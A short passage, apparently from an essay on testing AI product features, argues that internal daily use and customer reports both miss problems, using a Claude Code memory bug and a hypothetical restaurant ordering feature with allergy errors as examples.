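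Daily use also misses some problems. Anthropic's employees used Claude Code constantly and still missed the memory bug. People also adapt to a tool. After a month of ordering lunch through the feature, the restaurant's staff will have learned which phrases work. Customer reports cover more situations, but few people send them and fewer explain what went wrong. They are a reasonable way to learn that the confirmation messages are tiresome, but by the time a customer reports an allergy error, someone may have eaten the food.
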